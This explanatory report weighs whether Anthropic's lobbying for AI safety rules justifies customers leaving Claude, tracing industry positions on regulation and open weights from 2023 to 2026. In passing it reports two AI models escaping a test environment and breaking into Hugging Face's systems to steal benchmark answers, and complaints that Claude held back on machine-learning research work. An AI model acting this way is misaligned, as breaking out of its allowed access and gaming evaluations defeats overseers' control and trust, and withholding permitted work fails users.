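# Whether an AI company's support for safety regulation is a reason to avoid its products

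## What it means for an AI company to champion safety rules, and for a customer to object

Santiago Valdarrama, a software developer, praised Claude, the AI model sold by the American company Anthropic, but cancelled his subscription because Anthropic lobbies for safety rules on the most capable AI models. Other customers don't think a company's policy views are a reason to switch, and some prefer a company that asks for regulation. Knowing what these companies sell and who pays for it helps in judging between these positions, because the suspicion of Anthropic and any power its customers have over it both arise from those facts.

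### The companies and their customers

In this report, an AI company is one that trains its own large AI models. Examples are Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google, Meta and the French firm Mistral. A software developer is a person or firm that builds software with those models. News reports often call both "AI developers", even though the two can want opposite things from a law. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, because they need a threshold they can measure.

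Customers buy access to a model like Claude in one of three ways. Most individuals pay a flat monthly subscription. Most businesses buy metered access, where their own software sends requests to the model and the AI company charges by the amount of text sent and generated. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped subscribers from running outside agent programs on their flat fee, which starts at $20 a month, because such programs can work around the clock. Axios reported in *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) that those users would now have to pay by the amount they used. The third way is through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which resell access to Claude alongside their other computing services. According to Patience (2026), in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic books the full price of those sales as its own revenue.

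In October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public. It reported revenue of about $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of this came from enterprise customers, who pay according to how much they use. The person who announces a cancelled subscription online is therefore not the typical source of Anthropic's revenue. If 100,000 people dropped a $20 monthly plan for six months, Anthropic would lose $12 million, less than 0.1% of its revenue for that half-year.

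Many large customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice, while Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power whether or not anyone uses it. Kahn also reported that the company has been steering large customers into multi-year contracts that offer a discount in return for a fixed minimum spend. Anthropic sells no advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so it has no other line of business to make up the lost revenue when paying customers leave.

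### Open-weight and closed models

Training a model produces a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds. The maker of a closed model shares these weights only with licensed partners. Customers send requests and get answers, and the maker can monitor what they do, set the price and withdraw access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* describes open-weight models as cheaper and more flexible, but harder to control after release.

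Open-weight models are one option for a customer who wants to leave Claude. In *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*, Marble (2026) expected the switch to cause only a short-term loss of productivity, because the best open models were just a few months behind the leading ones. But he would not send clients' confidential data to the companies that host open models, and he found running them himself some mixture of expensive, complicated and slow.

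How a company distributes its models affects which laws benefit it. A company that sells closed models charges for something that open-weight rivals give away in a slightly weaker form, so it gains from any rule that burdens open-weight models more than its own. It also gains from limits on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, because distillation lets a rival cheaply reproduce much of an expensive model's ability. Opponents of these rules have money at stake too. A chip maker sells more chips when everyone can run models at home or in their own data centre, and an AI company that has fallen behind can hurt the leader by giving away a similar product. These financial interests do not determine a company's position. Google and OpenAI sell mostly closed models, yet both joined an industry letter supporting open weights in July 2026, as Axios reported in *Big Tech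 lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), while Anthropic did not.

Critics suspect regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense. Axios gave the ground for this suspicion in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), writing that closed-model companies "stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, partly concedes the point. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, he wrote that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would protect US AI companies from competition, but added that this "has never been my goal". He says he instead wants mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Amodei is an interested party, so his account of his own motives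 proves little. His commercial interest isn't strong evidence of them either, since a person who sincerely feared open-weight models might well build a company that sells closed ones.

### Four kinds of conduct

People who complain about Anthropic's safety agenda can mean different things. The Wall Street Journal gathered some of their complaints in July 2026, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 summarised its report in *抢伙伴业务、倡导封闭AI生态，硅谷掀起反Anthropic风潮* (2026). The summary includes alarm over Anthropic's warnings and political donations, anger at a model that declined to answer questions about AI research, and resentment that Anthropic had launched a design tool that competed with its own partner Figma. The last complaint has nothing to do with safety. The others concern four kinds of conduct.

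One way an AI company can champion safety rules is through politics, by backing laws and funding the people who might pass them. Anthropic has supported AI laws in American states and, according to Axios, proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its S-1 that it had backed political groups and expected to continue, even though its positions could bring "political backlash".

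An AI company can also warn the public about danger. Anthropic used its S-1 to tell prospective shareholders that the technology it sells could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that Amodei has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Vishal Misra, a vice dean at Columbia University's engineering school, told the Journal that the company spreads fear and then uses it as leverage for rules that suit it. Mowshowitz (2026), who does fear an AI catastrophe, thought instead that Anthropic was playing the danger down "quite a lot" in the filing to sound like a normal company, as he wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

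A company can also restrict its own products. In November 2026, after an engineer complained that Claude models "sabotage" machine learning research, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company does not degrade answers while the model is in use, but had limited some AI research skills when training its model Fable 5.2 (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). The engineer had by then written a small add-on that sends such work to competitors' models.

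Finally, a company can refuse certain customers or uses. Anthropic would not let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War then labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reported that the company was still fighting the label in court in October.

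These kinds of conduct sometimes overlap. When Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, it offered them only to organisations it had vetted, as Masnick recounted on the technology blog Techdirt. This both restricted a product and turned customers away. But a customer can object to one kind of conduct and not the others. Someone who distrusts government may for that reason dislike Anthropic's lobbying for a regulator and admire its refusal of the Pentagon. Someone who wants strict laws may still resent a limit that the company trained into a product they pay for. Marble said he turned to open models because of identity checks and new safeguards, and did not mention lobbying.

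At least one objection counts equally against product limits and refused customers, which is that no one should have the power to control who may do what with frontier models. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, the AI educator Andrew Ng treats restrictions by the US government and by Anthropic as two demonstrations of that power. But the objection also applies to every other closed model, so a customer who leaves Claude for ChatGPT on this ground still depends on a company with the same power.

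The four kinds also differ in whom they bind, which affects what a customer can achieve by leaving. People can escape a limit on Claude by switching to another product, but a law may also bind the companies they would switch to. Leaving over a product restriction therefore solves the customer's problem even if nobody else leaves. Leaving over lobbying helps only if it changes what the company does or how much it can spend, or if the customer wants to stop funding the lobbying.

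### Boycott, buycott and switching

A boycott is a refusal to buy from a company to protest against its conduct or change it. A buycott is buying from a company to reward its conduct. One person can do both at once. In March 2026, a blogger who writes as Socrates cancelled a paid ChatGPT subscription and switched to Claude after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI made its own deal. *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude* (Socrates, 2026) states that the reason was the two companies' values, not their technology.

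Most people who change suppliers do so because they have found something better or cheaper, or because the old product has let them down. One business customer quoted in *Silicon Valley Turns on Anthropic as Safety Rhetoric Clashes With Commercial Ambition* had standardised on particular Claude models, but Anthropic then discontinued them and raised the price. Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) is a long complaint about outages, billing and being locked in to Anthropic's own tools. Both complaints date from the summer of 2026, when the quarrel over open-weight models was at its loudest, so they could easily be mistaken for part of a political revolt.

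The three differ in the customer's motive, which can be identified by asking what would have changed the customer's decision. A boycotter would have stayed if the company had behaved differently, while a switcher would have left even if it had never hired a lobbyist. Valdarrama's case is useful because praise for the product rules out dissatisfaction with it as the motive. Most cases are less clear, since a customer annoyed by a price rise and a lobbying campaign in the same month may not know which one made them leave.

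All of this looks the same in a company's accounts, where a customer simply pays less or stops paying. Metered access makes the reason even harder to identify, because a business can move half of its requests elsewhere without cancelling anything, and a firm that buys Claude through Amazon may never deal with Anthropic at all. A customer may also leave without protesting or preferring another product. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, and a defence contractor might do so out of fear for its government work while privately agreeing with the company.

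Revenue totals are weak evidence of customers' motives, as Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 shows. Its revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, then grew by only about 45% in the third. A critic could blame a summer of bad publicity. Mowshowitz had other explanations: users disliked several Claude models in a row, OpenAI's rival model Astra was impressive, Anthropic's data retention terms for Fable caused trouble, and demand may dip in the summer anyway. He is probably right that product quality explains most of the slowdown, but a boycott worth one or two percent of revenue would be impossible to detect in those figures. Evidence about motive has to come from asking customers, or from sudden shifts in demand that follow a political event and match no change in the product.

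### Three questions about leaving

Arguments about these cancellations often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. Someone who says "It's my money" is defending a customer's right to leave over a company's support for regulation. The customer can have that right even if the support is a poor reason to leave, and the reason can be good even if leaving would achieve nothing.

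Customers are nearly always free to drop an AI company for any reason, including its lobbying. This freedom is less clear for people who spend other people's money. A manager who moves a whole firm to a weaker model on political grounds must answer to an employer and may be bound by a contract with a minimum spend.

Whether the reason is a good one depends on facts that the customer may have wrong. If Anthropic's proposals would shut out competitors without improving safety, its lobbying does harm, and a customer has reason not to help fund it. If the danger is real and the rules would reduce it, the lobbying serves the public, even though the company profits from it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation that must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against "the long-term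 benefit of humanity". That charter gives the company a stated reason to campaign for safety, but it does not show whether any particular bill the company supports is wise.

A customer can have an excellent reason to leave and still achieve nothing by it, while a misunderstanding can have a large effect if many large customers leave over it. Whether leaving works also depends on the customer's aim. If the aim is to make Anthropic drop its support for a bill, the company has to notice the loss, connect it with the bill and care enough to change its position. A customer who only wants to stop contributing money to that support succeeds as soon as they stop paying, provided they don't switch to a company that is lobbying for the same thing.

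## How AI companies divided over safety rules, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 OpenAI was the company best known for asking governments to regulate it. On 16 May its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI models above a certain level of capability and to take the licence away from companies that broke safety standards. Six days later he and two colleagues wrote in a blog post that companies and open-source projects should be free to build weaker models without licences or audits. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, published a similar plan the same month. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) reports that Microsoft wanted a new regulator to license both the release of models and the data centres that train them.

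Within months, OpenAI was among the first companies accused of seeking regulatory capture. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were all attempting it. Meta had begun releasing its Llama models as open weights, so it had more to lose from a licensing system than their companies did. OpenAI also supported regulation in general more readily than it supported specific rules. In June 2023, while Altman was touring the world calling for rules, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European Union officials in 2022 to soften the EU's AI Act.

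### California's SB 1047

A California bill, SB 1047, forced the companies to take positions on specific rules. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. It would have required the makers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue a company whose negligence led to a catastrophe.

Anthropic, now remembered as a supporter of SB 1047, did not support the early version. In a letter that July, it objected that the state could penalise a company for an inadequate safety plan before any harm had occurred. It preferred to let companies choose their own precautions and to hold them liable if those precautions failed. Legislators weakened the bill by adopting many of Anthropic's amendments, and on 21 August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said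 the company was not certain of this.

OpenAI and Google opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that frontier models raise national security questions, which Congress should handle, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Meta objected because it publishes the weights of its models. A company that does this cannot control what others do with modified copies, and Meta said that liability for those copies would deter anyone from publishing. Elon Musk, who owned the AI company xAI, called it "a tough call" but said California should probably pass the bill. It would have bound xAI as its models grew, but Musk was also suing OpenAI at the time, so his motives are open to question too.

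Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047 in 2024 alongside Meta, which was publicly warning that the bill would hurt open releases. If closed-model companies backed safety rules mainly to hold back open-weight rivals, OpenAI and Google should have supported the bill. Commercial interest may still explain each company's choice, but that interest must be more complicated than closed models against open ones. Companies that sell closed models also have to obey the rules, and two of the largest judged that the bill was not worth the burden it would place on them.

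### SB 53 and the charge of regulatory capture

OpenAI moved further from its old position in 2025. In March it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal testers. In May, two years after proposing licences, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead.

That summer Congress considered banning states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Anthropic opposed the ban, arguing that it would block state action without putting a federal rule in its place, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. California then passed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to the bill Newsom had vetoed. It requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols, protects whistleblowers and exempts smaller firms. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic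 of "regulatory capture"* cites Bloomberg's finding that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly. After the bill passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it".

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who led its policy work, published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. He compared the public to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds only clothes on a chair, but Clark thought people who looked closely at AI would find a real creature that nobody fully understands. He said he was optimistic about the technology and deeply afraid of it, and urged AI companies to be open about what they were seeing.

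David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Clark called the attack "perplexing". He told Bloomberg that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had failed to act. He compared the law to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules adopted early could prevent a harsh reaction like the one that had held back nuclear power.

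Amodei (2025) replied at greater length a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed to a $200 million agreement with the Department of War and to his public praise for President Trump's AI plan. He said he would rather have one federal standard than a patchwork of state laws, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for smaller companies. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

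That last argument answers only part of the accusation. The start-ups that buy from Anthropic are mostly software developers. Start-ups that train their own models compete with it, and a company can want its competitors to fail even if it wants its customers to flourish. The exemption is the better answer because it covers both kinds of start-up while they stay small. The record of SB 53 gives some support to Sacks's claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation, since no other large AI company was pushing for the bill. But Wiener was writing such bills before Anthropic supported any of them.

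### Election money

By then the dispute had moved into campaign finance. In August 2025 a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. The group wanted a single light set of federal rules and opposed state-by-state regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law similar to California's. Meta set up its own political committees.

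Anthropic joined the other side on 12 February 2026, when it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, run the group.

On these figures, Anthropic's side started with about a fifth of its opponents' money. Anthropic's $20 million came from company funds, while Brockman gave his own money, but he made part of his fortune at OpenAI. A customer who moves from Claude to ChatGPT to keep their subscription fee out of politics may therefore only be changing which side they help fund.

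### Anthropic's June 2026 proposal

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for transparency. It backed SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, which all concern what companies must disclose. In June 2026 its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that "the risks are clearly here" and that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". He modeled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers.

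The essay came with a detailed plan, the Advanced AI Framework. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* sets out its main terms:

- Companies would have to test their models for four dangers: help with biological weapons, large-scale discovery of security flaws, loss of control over autonomous systems, and AI that automates its own research.
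- They would publish summaries of the results, admit independent evaluators, maintain security programmes and issue regular risk reports.
- The government could block a model that posed a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation.
- Congress should override state safety laws only by passing a federal law at least as strong as the framework. States would keep their powers over matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

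The rules Anthropic (2026) proposed would apply only to the largest AI companies, including Anthropic. The company admitted in the proposal that it was more confident about some parts than others. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order reviving a government safety review of models before release. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted to go further and make testing mandatory. He thought still more aggressive rules might become necessary, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

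On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the administration ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic had no practical way to check the nationality of everyone on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide for nearly three weeks. It called the order disproportionate, said that other companies' models already offered the capability in question, and warned that the precedent could stop every new release in the industry.

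The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* observed that this was close to the argument that defenders of open models would make six weeks later: restricting one capable model takes it away from people who follow the rules and leaves the capability available elsewhere. The comparison is fair up to a point, but Anthropic's two positions are compatible. Someone can want a regulator with published tests and still object to a sudden order based on a disputed finding. The episode does undercut any assumption that Anthropic would always gain from a government that can stop releases, because Anthropic lost the use of its two best models when the government used that power.

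### The open-weights letter

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The White House accused Moonshot of building it by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

Officials had considered acting against Chinese open models before. PPC Land, drawing on an Axios report of 20 July, lists several abandoned plans, including putting Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist and making American firms that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation blocked them all. One unnamed source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration a proposal to ban open models. If that is right, Sacks's suspicion had some basis, though the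 source's account does not name Anthropic or anyone else.

On Friday 24 July a group of companies published an open letter to prevent restrictions. The first day's version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), gave three main reasons to value open models. Businesses and universities can build on them without paying frontier prices for every task. They create competition among makers of models, chips, cloud services and applications. And customers who run a model themselves keep control of their data and avoid being locked in to one supplier.

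The letter also makes a safety argument, which is where Amodei would disagree. The signatories conceded that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. In their view, a handful of closed models creates "single points of failure", while many outside researchers can examine an open model and fix its faults.

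What they asked of the government was fairly modest:

- more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and methods of evaluation
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- no sweeping limits on distillation, which they called a normal technique, with targeted legal remedies for unlawful copying from closed models

Twenty-five companies and organisations signed on the first day, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and Andreessen Horowitz. Over the weekend OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had absorbed Musk's xAI, added their names. By Monday 27 July, Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that had not signed.

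Reports give different numbers of signatories because the list kept growing. PPC Land gives 77 as of 24 July, but its list includes OpenAI and Google, so the count must come from after the weekend. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a count of 235 for 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the page that hosts the letter, gave more than 270 on 3 August. By then Amazon had also joined, so all three cloud companies that resell Claude had signed a letter that Anthropic would not sign.

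OpenAI and Google gave up little by signing the letter, which TechRadar called "vague and general enough" to read in several ways. It does not commit anyone to releasing weights, and it neither supports nor opposes mandatory testing. Nvidia had more to gain, since it stood to sell more chips, as Shepard (2026) pointed out. Customers can therefore infer little from a long list of signatures about how far the signatories agree on regulation.

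Critics still made a lot of Anthropic's absence. Sacks wrote that "they won't stop until they kneecap open source". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley thought the company was simply protecting its business. Anthropic did have an unusual commercial stake in the matter. If the White House was right about Kimi K3, Moonshot had copied Anthropic's model.

Amodei answered in a post on 27 July. In it, Anthropic denied ever asking for a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". Amodei accepted that open models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He also endorsed the letter's targeted legal and commercial measures against distillation, although he had in mind a crackdown on large Chinese operations, while the signatories were more concerned with protecting legitimate research.

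He rejected the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that spreading a capability widely necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. He thought tests before release should settle such questions.

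He asked for mandatory testing, action against distillation and, most important in his view, tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. He worried more about a Chinese army model that never leaves a military network than about a Chinese model that American businesses can download, and he thought only a shortage of chips would hold the army model back. Tighter chip controls would reduce Nvidia's sales.

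The two sides were closer than the reaction suggested, but they differ over what should happen when an open model fails a safety test. The maker of a closed model can add filters or limit who gets access, but most such remedies fail once anyone can download the weights. A uniform test would therefore probably stop more open models than closed ones of equal ability. Amodei's critics could be right that his rules would keep the most capable open models from being published, even though he opposes banning open models as a category. He hoped that new training methods might make open models safer, and cited joint research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that would narrow the gap between open and closed models if it succeeds.

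### Pacing the Frontier

Four days after the open-weights letter, employees of the same companies published a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier*. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI systems might soon do so much of the work of building their successors that progress would outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. It asked the US government to support international work on the methods and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" AI that builds AI, but did not yet call for a slowdown.

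A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to steal a benchmark's answers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. They wanted government involvement because no company can slow down alone without losing ground to less careful rivals. Altman drew a similar conclusion on a podcast quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026): "We may have to pace the rate of AI development."

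This list grew too. A copy saved on 28 July in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan reported more than 1,200 the next day, and Willison counted 1,324 on 2 August. The signatories included Amodei and Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement as companies.

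At Meta, staff and management took opposing positions. On the day the statement appeared with Zhao's name on it, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Earlier, in September 2024, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, which several of those companies opposed. The signatories are a small, self-selected minority of the companies' staff, so neither list shows what most employees think. But a customer who picks a company for its stance on regulation is picking its management's stance, and some of its most senior researchers may disagree.

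Critics of the statement repeated the accusation that large companies use safety to shut out competitors. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, asked why people who run AI companies needed Washington's help, since "they could just stop". The signatories answered that a company that stopped alone would only hand the lead to someone else. The economist Christian Catalini applied the same reasoning to countries, asking why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The signatories recognised this problem in calling for an international effort, but they did not explain how to get China to agree.

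### From September to December 2026

By September the heads of several AI companies were calling for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed international coordination to slow the release of models and a treaty with China modelled on the nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but warned against letting a few organisations concentrate the power of AI.

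The agreement did not extend to legislation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of Senate talks on a bipartisan bill, while Anthropic and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Anthropic also disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make large AI companies hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. In October, the leak of Anthropic's own bill put the company on the defensive.

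OpenAI made a further proposal on 30 November. Brockman, who had helped to fund Leading the Future, and Altman wrote that AI companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities and should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that they did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that did not. The proposal was a large shift for Altman, who had earlier called government approval "disastrous". But Anthropic's plan gives a government agency the power to stop a release, and OpenAI had still not said whether it wanted any agency to have that power.

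Three federal bills had been proposed by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast capabilities grow. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

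The bills were too new for the companies' reactions to be clear, so the last column of the table compares the bills with each company's earlier proposals. The entries on testing mostly follow the comparison that Pielemeier and colleagues published in November. It leaves out Nvidia and SpaceX, whose views on testing are harder to establish. Microsoft's fullest plan is still the one from 2023.

| Company | Pre-release testing | Open weights | Federal bills |
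|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wants a government agency to test frontier models and block dangerous ones | Did not sign the July letter; opposes a general ban; wants the same tests for open and closed models | Close to its own proposal, which also includes a power to block and protects state laws from a weaker federal one |
| OpenAI | Wants a federal testing centre but has not said whether it could stop a release; proposes shared capability limits | Signed over the weekend of 25–26 July | Has backed a national standard, but its proposals leave open the power to block that all three bills contain |
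| Google | Wants companies to certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Signed over the weekend of 25–26 July | Its plan avoids the discretionary power to block that the bills would create |
| Meta | Rejects review before release; offers the government access to partly trained models instead | Signed on 24 July | At odds with all three, since it says that even a month's delay could cost America its lead |
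| Microsoft | Proposed licences for models in 2023 | Signed on 24 July | Its 2023 plan most resembles the MONITOR Act |
| Nvidia | Unclear; chief executive Jensen Huang says open models help researchers to evaluate safety | Signed on 24 July; Huang defended open models to House members on 1 December | Unclear |
| SpaceX/xAI | Unclear; Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024 | Signed over the weekend of 25–26 July | Unclear |

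## The case for leaving: the company lobbies for rules that would hurt its competitors

Santiago Valdarrama, who liked Claude but objected to Anthropic's lobbying, cancelled his subscription in July 2026, the month in which Anthropic declined to sign the open-weights letter. He had an interest in the dispute himself, since software developers gain when the companies that sell AI models have to compete on price. The argument for following his example has five steps:

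1. Anthropic sells closed models and has not released an open-weight one.
2. Open-weight models limit what it can charge, because a customer who finds Claude too expensive can download something nearly as good.
3. Anthropic asks governments for rules that would burden those open models.
4. Customers' subscriptions pay for the lobbying.
5. A customer who wants open competition should therefore stop subscribing.

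Nobody disputes the first step, and the second has some support. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a Silicon Valley backlash* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's July report, describes start-up founders, software executives and AI researchers who had moved their budgets to far cheaper open-weight models, many of them Chinese. A seller whose customers can switch like this has to be cautious about raising prices.

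But the limit was not tight in 2026. Axios observed in the same month that enterprise customers were still paying premium prices for Claude. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its net revenue retention was about 900% at the end of September, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Claude might have cost even more without open rivals, but the accounts can't show that.

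Open models also compete on reliability. The day after the US government's order took Fable 5 offline in June, the Chinese company Zhipu launched its GLM-5.2 model and cited the order as proof that customers could not depend on American models. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web.

The letter critics usually cite is weak evidence for the third step, because Anthropic only declined to sign it, and that is not lobbying. A letter Anthropic sent to the Senate Banking Committee in June is better evidence. In it, Anthropic accused Alibaba, a Chinese competitor that publishes open models, of the largest distillation campaign yet known against Anthropic's models, and asked lawmakers to look at Alibaba's conduct. People disagree about whether the rules Anthropic wants would hurt its competitors more than Anthropic itself, and a customer who thinks they would not has no reason to go on to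 the fourth step.

### The critics and their interests

Several of the best-known critics had something to gain. Bill Gurley, a general partner at the venture capital firm Benchmark, wrote that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Venture capitalists own shares in start-ups that pay for AI models, so they benefit when models get cheaper. Kai-Fu Lee, who said the companies missing from the letter were more interesting than those on it, founded 01.AI, a Chinese start-up that makes open models and competes directly with Anthropic. David Sacks, who told the rest of the industry to watch Anthropic "like a hawk", is also a venture capitalist and had advised the administration that was in a legal fight with the company.

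These interests are a reason to check the critics' claims, but they don't make the claims false. Gurley's point is about how Anthropic earns its money, which anyone can confirm in its S-1. People with less at stake have said similar things, including James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat at the Center for European Policy Analysis, who told the New York Post, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). His remark is true of many regulations, including good ones, so it can justify suspicion of Anthropic's proposals but can't show that they are bad.

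Mike Masnick of Techdirt, who has no obvious stake in a rival model, goes further than the other critics. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), whose full title continues "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good," charges that a company doesn't need to ask for a ban if it can get limits on the things that make open models competitive, such as distillation.

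Masnick compares open-weight models to Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. He expects organisations to use frontier models for their hardest work and open models for much of the rest. Whichever open model becomes the standard would then be the foundation for a generation of software. The leading candidates are Chinese, and he thinks American restrictions would only guarantee that the standard is foreign.

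He also rejects the word "theft" for distillation. He says a company that distils a model compares its own model's answers with those of a stronger one and adjusts its model, which he considers a form of learning. He thinks Anthropic's complaint is hypocritical, since it had to pay a settlement over a library of pirated books. He doubts that Moonshot could have built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days before the June order took it offline.

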